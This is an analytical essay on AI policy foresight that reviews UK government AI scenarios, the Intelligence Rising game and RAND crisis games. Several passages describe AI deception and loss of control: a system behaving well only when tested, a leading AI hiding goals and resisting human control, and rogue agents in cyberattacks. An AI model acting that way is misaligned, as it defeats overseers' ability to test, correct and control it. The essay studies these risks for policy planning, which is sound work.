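| **Narrow access** | None | AI Disrupts the Workforce, Knife's Edge, AI Disappoints |
| **Wide access** | Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI "Wild West" | None |

AI is unsafe in both scenarios with wide access and safe in all three with narrow access. The scenario builders chose that combination, so testing a policy against the scenarios can't show what openness does by itself. An official testing a plan to support open-source AI would find serious misuse in both of the scenarios where open-source AI flourishes, and might conclude that openness caused it.

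Five scenarios can't cover every combination, so an empty cell isn't necessarily a mistake. There are also reasons to doubt that widely available AI would be safe, since it is hard to monitor and its original developer can't control what others do with it. The absence of closed but unsafe AI is harder to defend. The experts thought that high capability was compatible with controlled access and also with low safety, and a powerful, closed and unsafe system would have matched both judgements.

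The Knife's Edge narrative does describe such a danger. Its evaluators can't tell whether the system behaves well only because it recognises that they are testing it, and some researchers fear that it could evade its guardrails. Yet the scenario scored 4 for safety. Someone who chose scenarios by their scores, without reading the whole narrative, could easily have missed the problem.

The same procedure reveals other gaps. No scenario combines wide use with low safety. None combines low capability with wide access, although the experts considered these a strong match because open-source developers would catch up if the leading companies slowed down. No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, so the set can't show how a policy would perform if countries worked together closely.

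The experts associated strong cooperation with controlled access, safer systems and wider use, and they listed five of the six possible pairs among these four outcomes as good matches. Strong cooperation was therefore more likely left out because such a future would have been too pleasant for the set than because it seemed implausible.

### No British policy, no good outcome and no odds

The team deliberately included no largely benign scenario. Most of the experts thought governments would have to act to control the risks and secure the benefits, and the team had decided that no scenario would include a new British policy. It described a positive future separately, with better public services, faster science and less isolation, but did not score it. Leaving out a benign scenario kept attention on problems that officials might prefer to avoid. It also left officials without a scenario for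 examining questions that arise when AI works well, such as who should receive the gains or how long an international agreement would last.

GO-Science left British policy out of the scenarios so that people could use them to compare the world with and without a proposed measure, such as a new regulator. It accepted that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The choice seems right for testing a single proposal. It is less suitable for finding conflicts between policies, because an official who adds one rule to a scenario with no other British policies won't see that another department is about to encourage what the rule forbids.

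The scenarios also have no assigned probabilities. In 2026, GO-Science explained that scenarios are for cases where people don't know even the range of possible outcomes, and that more data or calculation can't remove this kind of uncertainty. Its scenarios also overlap, and the real future may contain parts of several, so any probabilities given to them would not have to add up to 100% the way probabilities of separate outcomes do.

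Judgements about likelihood still shaped the 2023 set. Besides its five scenarios, it listed ten "wildcards" that the team considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, AI improves itself until it surpasses everyone at every task. In another, people grow attached to AI assistants and campaign to protect them. In a third, called "social dilution", people become less sociable because AI meets their social needs. Similar ideas appear in the main narratives of the 2026 set. Even in its mildest scenario, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance.

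The 2023 team had thought of emotional dependence on AI but set it aside as unlikely. Its positive future also includes companionship as a remedy for isolation. Someone who later checked only the five main scenarios would have wrongly concluded that nobody had raised emotional dependence.

### What 32 members of the public said

The government also asked a research company, Thinks, to discuss the first set of scenarios with members of the public. Thinks recruited 32 people from three places, with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI, and each took part in two workshops. They ranked safety above capability and wider use. They wanted the government to protect jobs, and they supported using the profits from AI to retrain people who lost their jobs. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, in which, one participant said, "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

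That preference is weak evidence of what the public wants. The group was small, the work was rushed, and all the scenarios emphasised risks. GO-Science concedes that this emphasis probably helps explain why participants found opportunities harder to imagine. However, participants had expressed more worry than excitement before they saw any scenario.

The workshops were more useful as a check on the experts' priorities. Participants repeatedly worried that people would lose social connections and forget how to do things for themselves. The experts had covered the loss of social connections largely in a wildcard. The team had already chosen the five scenarios, so participants could comment on them but couldn't add a sixth. GO-Science drew three key messages for policymakers from the participants' views on priorities, risks and opportunities. In all three, it advised policymakers to consider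 how to communicate with the public, and none included a suggestion to give social connection a larger place in the scenarios.

The team used desk research, expert workshops and peer review to develop the 2026 scenarios. It thanked 16 outside experts by name, from universities, think tanks and companies such as Google DeepMind and IBM. None was listed as representing a trade union, although AI's effect on jobs was by then one of the main subjects.

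### Published 15 months after its date

The team worked fast in 2023 because it wanted the scenarios ready for the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. The finished report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. Nearly 20 government bodies had contributed, so some officials must have known the scenarios long before outside critics could read them.

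The delay made the scenarios' turning points much less useful. Each narrative listed turning points in 2025 that might lead to its version of 2030, but a third of that year had passed by the time the public could read them. In AI "Wild West", companies from authoritarian states begin to sell AI around the world in 2025 and attract users with low prices and advanced abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent. If the narrative had been public in early 2024, readers could have treated that turning point as an early warning.

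By 2026, GO-Science considered its 2023 scenarios out of date for four main reasons: chatbots had developed into autonomous agents, investment and use had risen sharply, China had taken the lead in open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and the United States had moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" policy. The 2023 scenarios had included most of these developments in some form, so their errors were mainly about timing.

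Autonomous agents are the clearest example. The 2023 team imagined them but expected them several years too late, and many other groups have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a system that can work on one task for days or weeks appears as 2030 approaches. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tracks how long people take to do the software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. GO-Science reports that this task length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and it cites early signs that models could do some coding tasks that take weeks.

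The 2023 set made the opposite error about a financial crash. AI Disappoints includes an "AI bust" in 2025 that causes a brief financial crisis, but the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. Two of the 2026 scenarios still include a crash, now in 2028. The 2023 set was about right on the timing of Chinese models but less exact on their form, since it described cheap commercial services and included little about powerful models that people could download.

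The change in American policy comes closest to a true omission. The 2023 narratives contain plenty of rivalry between countries, but the American government never abandons its own safety policy. The nearest match is another wildcard, in which competing states disregard safety. The American government also never takes control of the leading AI companies in the 2023 scenarios, whereas in 2026 it partly does.

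The 2023 scenarios also attributed future progress to more data and computing power during training, or to a new design. They missed the gains from reasoning models, as did the IAPS survey's list a year later. This omission probably mattered less to officials, who needed to prepare for more capable AI whatever produced it.

The authors chose which changes since 2023 to include in these comparisons, so the first set of scenarios may look better than it was. Any development that neither team noticed would be missing.

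### What changed in the 2026 set

The new team kept the original uncertainties, with small changes, and added a sixth, labour displacement. In 2023 this had been part of "use", which mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. AI Disrupts the Workforce scored only 3 for use, while Knife's Edge, in which few jobs disappear overall, scored 5. These scores would have misled an official looking for the scenario with the most job losses.

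GO-Science renamed the "safety" category "security", which it describes as one of several changes to make the titles clearer, but the category's contents also changed. Malicious use moved into it from "use", and bias, which was listed alongside alignment in 2023, is no longer part of it. Reducing bias was one of three actions expected to help in every 2023 scenario, but it is absent from the key findings of 2026. The scales now have no obvious place for harms such as a biased system wrongly refusing someone's benefit claim. The new narratives also lack the section on the environment that each of the old ones had.

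The team rewrote all the evidence and narratives, but most of the scenarios have a clear predecessor. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and GO-Science reports no new shortlist or vote. Instead, it revised four scenarios and added one, Augmented Growth. The new scores are:

| Scenario (2026) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
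|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An appendix gives Slow Burn a score of 2 for access.) The scores show only where each scenario lies within its own set. A capability score of 1 in 2026 still means AI substantially better than anything available when the team was writing, so comparing scores directly with those of 2023 would be misleading, and it is safer to compare the gaps in each set.

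Take-Off fills the most serious gap. In this scenario, the American government and the leading companies jointly control the best AI, and the public gets weaker systems that are about six months behind. The leading system has secretly acquired goals that lead it to resist human control, and it hides them well enough that each incident looks isolated. Take-Off is also the first scenario in either set in which people use unsafe AI very widely. It succeeds Knife's Edge, whose safety score was lowered from 4 to 1 to better reflect its themes.

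In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions, new jobs appear and the economy booms. The scenario fills the gap on cooperation, with a score of 5, but cooperation at this level is still fairly modest. Allies agree on safety standards, while other countries comply only partly and some may be cheating. The scenario also fits poorly with the rule against including British policy, because the allies include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. It is hard to see how Britain could help set international standards without its government acting.

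Open Frontier fills a third gap, slow progress with wide access, but the revision created new ones. The 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI combined very high capability with wide access and low use. In the 2026 set, wide access appears only where progress has slowed, and the most capable AI is widely adopted. GO-Science acknowledges the second limitation, noting that law, culture or organisational problems could keep people from using even very capable systems. Neither set includes AI that is both widely available and secure.

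Take-Off has the highest score for capability and the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails in that scenario, an official can't tell whether the cause was very capable AI, deceptive AI or an arms race. A second high-capability scenario with better security would separate these causes.

The scores leave out an important assumption behind the scenarios with more adoption and displacement, which is that Britain keeps its access to the leading models. In Take-Off, Britain gets them late and with limits. The possibility that the United States shuts out its allies comes up only in the outlook for the 2030s. A hospital trust that relies on an American model would probably want to test that possibility first.

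### How officials run a stress test

In 2023, GO-Science gave policy teams a grid with the scenarios across the top and four questions down the side. For each scenario, a team works out what would help or hinder its policy, whether people in 2030 would call the policy a success, who would gain or lose, and what the team would have to start, stop or change now. It then looks across the rows for actions that would help in several futures. Teams can also test their plans against wildcards and other shocks, or play the scenarios as games.

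If Britain required every AI model to pass a government safety test before a company could sell it there, the rule would probably work in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier it would miss much of the danger, because people could download untested models from many countries. In Augmented Growth it could build on standards that the allies already share. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users. The government could easily find these companies but would struggle to refuse their models, because Britain depends on them.

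In Take-Off, by contrast, the leading system is skilled at deception and could pass the test, so the rule might seem to work while it was failing. Officials might respond by continuing to test models after release and asking for access to developers' internal records. They would have been less likely to think of this if they had chosen scenarios from the 2023 set by safety score.

The 2026 report includes one real use of the scenarios, by the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the health system would use it and who would benefit. It therefore chose the three scenarios with higher AI capability, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

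The department's decision to assume advanced AI looks sensible, but it excluded Open Frontier, the only scenario with very wide access. None of the remaining three scores above 3 for access. The department therefore left out a future in which clinics and patients run cheap models that no supplier monitors, only because the scenarios' authors had tied wide access to slow progress. Interviewees could have raised the subject anyway, but the chosen scenarios gave them little reason to.

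The case study explains the method but reports no change to a health policy. GO-Science says departments have used the first set widely and that it is in regular demand, but neither of its reports names a policy that a department changed, delayed or dropped after a stress test. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the exercises recommended to departments but gives no results. Some changes may have gone unpublished, since officials often revise a proposal before anyone outside sees it. A short public note after each test on what the team changed and why would be much better evidence than a statement that the scenarios are popular.

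### The 2026 set after six months

The scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early to say which comes closest, but the slow end of their range already looks doubtful. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 still has difficulty producing novel insights. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Computers can check mathematical proofs, and both scenarios allow for AI that outperforms experts where answers can be checked. AI could still be much weaker at negotiation or strategy. But "limited at producing novel insights" no longer describes what AI can do in mathematics, and it won't in 2030.

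The report also contains two different rates of progress. According to an annex, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, 4 minutes in March 2024 would have become about 40 minutes by February 2026. The 12 hours reported in the introduction imply a doubling roughly every three months. Neither rate has to hold until 2030, but a department that planned with the slower one would expect AI to be far less capable by the end of 2027.

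The fastest scenario, Take-Off, may also be too slow. In it, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that this will happen before 2028. If it does, departments will have at least a year less to prepare than the scenario suggests.

Take-Off's combination of closed and unsafe AI has proved a good addition. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did this, British users could lose access to the best AI without any action by the American government. None of the five scenarios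 covers a loss of access caused by a company's decision.

The scenarios match the current state of open-weight models less well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model, from China, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In Transformation Economy the gap is around 18 months, and in Take-Off the main developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. Open Frontier has strong open models, but only after progress slows. An official who wants to test a policy against both rapid progress and strong open models would have to write a new scenario or return to Unpredictable Advanced AI, which was merged into Take-Off in June.

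## Intelligence Rising: 43 role-play games about competition to build advanced AI

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three researchers ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-play game in which teams compete to build very advanced AI. In a role-play game, the players decide what each government and company will do, whereas a scenario's writers decide this in advance.

Intelligence Rising began as a much looser exercise. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk got the idea in 2017 from a three-person role-play in Oxford, "which did not end well", according to the centre's *Intelligence Rising* page. Avin and other researchers developed the game from 2018. In the early sessions, players could often choose their own roles, such as a president, a company head or a campaigner, and try anything they had time for (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020, *Exploring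 AI Futures Through Role Play*). A five-day workshop in 2019 produced fixed teams and written rules. The designers moved the game online in 2020 and resumed in-person sessions in 2022.

### How a game works

A game usually has four teams of two or three people, who play the United States, China, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. It lasts four to six rounds, each of which takes about 30 minutes and represents two years. Every team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. Teams also have AI "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power.

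Teams spend talent on a technology tree, a chart of inventions in which each level unlocks the next. A general language model, for example, adds a point of talent and lets its owner develop automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. The top level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Its two forms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which pursues goals of its own, and a broad collection of AI services.

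Under the rules in the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins by developing transformative AI safely, or by raising one of its four scores three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety work.

Suppose Alphabet has four units of talent halfway through a game and wants a better language model. During negotiations, it assures the American government that safety comes first, and the government offers visas for foreign researchers in return. Each team then commits to two actions, at least one of them public, without knowing what the others have chosen. Alphabet publicly joins a safety partnership and secretly tries to recruit Tencent's researchers. China publicly proposes a treaty and secretly sends hackers after Alphabet's research.

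Alphabet must also assign its four units of talent. The facilitator rolls one six-sided die for each unit, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If a project needs only one success, putting all four units into the new model gives it a 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 80% chance. Moving two units to safety research lowers that chance to 1 − (2/3)² = 56% and gives the safety project the same chance. Alphabet's players don't know whether Tencent is also moving talent to safety.

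The facilitator resolves everything at once, announces the public results and tells teams privately about their secret ones. If China's hackers succeed, Alphabet may not find out until the last round. If the new model succeeds, it may create a "concern", such as disinformation, which lowers global stability unless somebody deals with it. Players can also propose actions no rule covers, such as nationalising a company, and the facilitator decides on the spot what that would require.

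### What the facilitators remember

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what the three facilitators learned from almost 200 hours of play. It draws mainly on their recollections, not records of moves. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but it has forms for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. The facilitators separately listed what policymakers should know, what kept happening in play and how their own views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped their answers.

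The result includes 12 clusters of recurring patterns but very few counts of the games in which they occurred. Readers learn that a pattern appeared in "quite a few games", which could mean eight or twenty-five.

Races were among the most common patterns. When research was public, the companies almost always advanced as fast as they could. Company players spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but they put most of their talent into capabilities and turned to safety research just before the end. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to keep it from finishing. Often more than one team reached transformative AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system led to a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 49% of the time.

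Agreements to slow down or to build the technology jointly were rare, and somebody usually broke them. The best endings tended to follow agreements that began early and included strict checks. Some teams paused development before reaching the top of the technology tree, which often prevented a catastrophe. But no team that was ready to deploy transformative AI delayed over safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost all games.

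American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, while the Chinese government and company teams worked almost as a single team. The Chinese players spent most of their turns at the same table without anyone telling them to. Late in the game, governments often tried to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them.

Policy rarely kept up with the technology. Some government players were still working on disinformation and data rules while companies were already automating jobs on a large scale. In the study's example, global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

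### Patterns that the rules helped to create

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant rule beside most of these patterns, so readers can check how much of each one came from the design:

| Pattern in play | Rule or ruling behind it |
|---|---|
| Companies race | New technologies bring talent and money, and safely building transformative AI wins the game |
| Governments react late | Companies' products keep creating problems unless governments act early |
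| Nationalisation is easier in China | The American team has to pass extra checks, which stand for resistance in Congress and legal challenges |
| American policy changes abruptly | Dice help decide a US election every second turn |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |
| AI advances very fast | The designers chose a pace faster than their own median estimates |

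The reasoning behind the row on nationalisation is circular. The facilitators believe that nationalisation would meet more resistance in the US than in China, so they make it harder in the games, and the study then reports that it is easier in China. The belief may well be right, but the games add no evidence for it.

The game's purpose creates a similar problem. Its designers built it mainly for teaching, and one of their aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so a game that does its job well will produce dangerous races.

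The refusal to delay deployment looks like better evidence, since facilitators explicitly offered the alternative and many players already cared about safety. But neither way of winning rewards a team for waiting, and the game has to end in an afternoon, so there are no later years in which caution could help a team. The designers could easily test the effect of these rules by adding a shared victory for teams that stop in time.

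### The facilitator's influence

Stephen Downes-Martin, who studies war games, argues that the people who rule on players' moves are "dominant players" rather than impartial controllers. In *Adjudication* (2013), he warns that common methods become unreliable when a game explores a new problem with little experience or data to draw on. Competition over transformative AI is such a problem. Intelligence Rising's three facilitators also designed the game, compared notes between sessions and co-wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the game's stories in particular directions.

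An experiment with AI judges suggests how much rulings can matter. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) took 378 actions from nine games of a different exercise, kept every die roll the same, and varied only the method for setting the number that a roll had to reach. When a judge could choose that number freely, 14–16% of outcomes changed on a second run. When the judge started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, only 3–6% changed.

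A panel of four AI judges reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 actions, but the total number of successes rose by only 8 because the changes went in both directions. Checking the overall success rate would therefore have missed most of the differences. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein reran a judge. Another finding depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one game, on one rerun.

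The experiment didn't test human facilitators and can't show which rulings were correct. But it suggests that in the 43 games, patterns that build up over many decisions, such as racing, deserve more trust than endings that depend on one ruling. In Intelligence Rising, a single safety roll can decide whether humanity survives.

### Who played

Other patterns may reflect who played. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Five were held at Effective Altruism conferences, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk or work on it. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and one in Singapore, the only game in Asia.

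Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in the games, China usually acted more responsibly and predictably than the United States. This finding mostly shows how Western players imagine the Chinese government. The researchers concede that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and that players who feel confident in a role may still portray it inaccurately.

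The groups that booked games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities. The study has no separate category for governments, although it lists three groups as "other". In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher said he wanted to run the game in Washington, especially for members of the Trump administration. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises built around a simulated meeting of senior American security officials.

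Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict what people will do. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which experts and novices were both poor at predicting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that acted out the roles together did much better. But predicting one decision in a defined conflict is much easier than simulating a decade of new technology, so the experiments offer only modest support for a game like Intelligence Rising.

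A better test is whether other people's games produce the same patterns, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask other teams to build such games. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes more than 30 runs of a separate exercise. All of them included cyberattacks and some included an invasion of Taiwan, both of which also came up in Intelligence Rising. However, the AI Futures Project's exercise starts after China has stolen the leading American model, so cyberattacks were to be expected.

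### Questions the games raised

A pattern that comes from the rules can still lead to a good question if players need an answer that nobody has prepared. The best candidate is what the leading country could offer the one about to lose. Teams in second place attacked partly because they thought a rival's transformative AI could threaten their state's existence. The facilitators came to believe that a good ending often requires an agreement to protect each state's autonomy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe such agreements as understudied, and this looks like a sidelined question. The main difficulty is that the winner could break its promise, so countries would need to inspect each other's most sensitive projects.

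The games also raised the question of government control of AI companies. The US government and the companies repeatedly formed partnerships late in the games, and the study recommends preparing legal options for nationalisation, with safeguards, before they are urgently needed. GO-Science did not include a partial US takeover until its 2026 scenarios. Officials who had played Intelligence Rising might have tested their plans against one sooner.

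Players also resisted one future that the facilitators considered plausible, in which a single company becomes rich enough to control what happens to everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a potential blind spot and cite the East India Company as a precedent, though they accept that the players may have been right about markets. The Delphi panel on the EU's AI Act seems to have accepted a milder version more readily, in which power is concentrated in a few American companies.

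The game probably lost some questions when it moved from free play to fixed rules. Early sessions touched on religion, new social movements, social robots, health and the environment. None of these is among the 12 clusters, and neither is emotional dependence on AI. The designers had tried including teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it directly, but found that these teams rarely affected the outcome. Leaving them out was reasonable in a game about who wins, but it also removed the players most likely to ask what happens to everybody else. Avin and colleagues had already listed the focus on powerful actors as a limitation in 2020.

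The designers set a pace of AI progress that they thought was unrealistically fast, but by 2024 the real pace was surprisingly close to it. The game was less accurate about companies. It included start-ups only as outside shocks, although some were leading the field by then, and it had trouble representing firms that release their models for anyone to download.

### The case for the game as training

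The facilitators make a more convincing case for the game as training than as a forecast. They report that playing makes drastic change seem possible, lets people discuss ideas they might avoid at work, and teaches them that other teams can ruin a good plan. They say players also learn how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. These are impressions from conversations during and just after games. The team was preparing a separate evaluation based on surveys and interviews.

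The best-documented changes of mind are those of the facilitators, who became more worried that an AI race could cause a war. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race, provided that an agreement protected Western states' autonomy. The training game clearly persuaded the people who run it, but that doesn't guarantee that their new views are correct.

### An AI race with animal advocates

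In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation that works for the welfare of all sentient beings, brought 19 leaders of the animal movement together in Warsaw for a role-play game. It had four rounds and lasted three hours. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how the players took the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media.

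The organisers had adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise. Their story began in January 2029, when China was introducing AI-managed farms for caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

The advocates achieved little. Their campaigns in Africa had almost no effect on consumers, because the chicken was cheap and easy to buy. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture, and the strike succeeded briefly, until AGI made them replaceable. The American government banned cultivated meat in the first round and later took away some organisations' non-profit status. By the end, a brief agreement to pause AI had collapsed and China was stockpiling food for a war. An earlier run with an animal welfare scenario had ended similarly, with conflict between the United States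 and China overshadowing animal welfare.

Much of this could come from the game's design. The organisers started with a game about an AI race and gave campaigners three hours to use methods that normally take years. One participant thought the animal groups were "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had planned a strategy beforehand. Sentient Futures would require more actions to focus on animals if it ran the game again. That would probably produce more ideas about animals, but the organisers could no longer observe whether governments forget them.

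The AI Futures Project reports that only a few of its runs ended in a world war, so the rules did not make one inevitable. But the Warsaw players only came close to war, so the two endings are loosely similar, and the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

The choice of players can support either interpretation. Animal advocates played the presidents and company heads, so the result partly reflects how little they expect from such people. But even leaders of the animal movement gave animals little priority once they had a country or company to run. Real officials, most of whom care less about animals, would probably do no better in a similar crisis.

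A control game would help separate these explanations. Organisers could replace the animal advocates with representatives of hospital patients or fishing communities and leave everything else unchanged. If the conflict sidelined them too, the result would show how a threat of war affects almost any other subject and would reveal little about animals in particular.

The smaller events in the game may be more useful than its ending. Welfare groups and meat producers began to agree on what AI-managed farms should measure to show how the animals were doing. They stopped because no law, enforcement or commitment from retailers backed the measurements. Officials can check now whether their own rules for automated farms have the same gap, which would matter even if the United States and China remained at peace.

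## RAND's crisis games and the agent break-in of July 2026

RAND, the American research institute, runs role-play games in which the players form a single team that advises the president of the United States during a crisis caused by AI. In one game, AI agents carry out a cyberattack, and the players don't know at first who is behind it. Nine months after RAND published the results, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. For more than a week, neither company knew where the attack had come from.

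### Two hours and two turns

RAND calls the series "Day After" AGI games. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises rather than in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody can say what form they will take. RAND therefore uses the games to identify judgements the players struggled to make, capabilities they wished they had, and plans that somebody should write beforehand.

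A game has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In the standard version, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on the crisis. They then discuss options that their imaginary staff have drafted and agree on what to recommend. In the second turn, the expert brings new facts, which usually make things worse, and the players review their earlier decisions in light of them. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that little else has changed by then.

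Each game takes two hours, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

This format lacks the unexpected moves by an opponent that Thomas Schelling valued in games, because nobody in the committee room plays China, the attacker or an AI company. Any surprises come from whoever wrote the script. The games should therefore be better at finding questions that lack resources than questions nobody has thought of.

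### An attack with no known attacker

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible.

The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If they thought China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to discourage China from moving on Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they thought an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread. The first and last responses conflict, because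 a government mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait would find it hard to ask for China's help in the same week.

The players predictably talked a lot about attribution, since the script withheld the attacker's name and asked them what to do about that. The conflict between the responses is more informative, because it means a wrong first guess could rule out the right response later. The players also suggested steps worth taking whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

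In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. Players in all four runs wanted to strike back but were unsure how. They also asked for insight into a rogue agent's motives so they could try to communicate with it.

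### What the committee lacked

Smith and colleagues list seven missing capabilities, and for most of them they say how many of the four runs raised the subject:

| Missing capability | What the players said about it | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down selected machines | Needs the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad, and perhaps a physical switch in each machine | All |
| Rapid analysis of AI systems | Should identify an agent's owner and distinguish an accident from an attack, but most experts work for private companies | All |
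| Deterring other states | Rivals might take advantage while the United States was busy | Not given |
| Counterattacking the agents | Ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons | All |
| Trusted communications | The agents would probably have compromised ordinary networks | One |
| Backup systems | For finance, food, health care and similar services | All |
| A back channel to China | Officials should set it up before a crisis | All |

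The players also found that some plans were missing. They wanted one for shutting down infrastructure without disastrous effects on the people who rely on it. They didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted plans for rapid international cooperation, for continuing to develop AI defences during an attack, and for engaging an opponent that exists mainly in cyberspace. Two groups asked for a plan for talking to the public but couldn't agree on what to tell people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

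Most of these look like unresourced questions. Officials have long known that they might have to disconnect a power station in an emergency, but the players doubted that anyone had worked out how to do it on this scale. They could be wrong, because an official in one department may not know what another has prepared, and Smith and colleagues did not compare the list with existing plans.

The choice of players also affected the list. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the four runs, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. Only one run had only players with government experience. No player came from a company that makes robots or runs power grids, although the players repeatedly said that a shutdown would depend on such companies. An engineer from one of them could have told the committee which machines it was possible to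 switch off.

Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again and give players some of the missing capabilities, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. This is a good idea because a capability that players ask for may make little difference once they have it.

### From viruses to jobs

Other games in the series produced overlapping lists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a game in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. The players had to judge whether such claims were true, and they wanted the government to have its own way to check them.

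For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence work and a way to monitor who was acquiring the technology. They disagreed about whether governments would achieve more by restricting AI models or by focusing on the people most likely to misuse them.

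All three scenarios point to a need for better information about AI and its effects. Their agreement is only modest evidence of that need, because the same RAND centre designed the scenarios and several of the same people wrote the reports.

RAND has also run the games with people from outside government. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) combines 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The two scenarios were called Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job too quickly for existing safety nets to cope. RAND concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has, so the main missing capability is economic support that can work at that speed.

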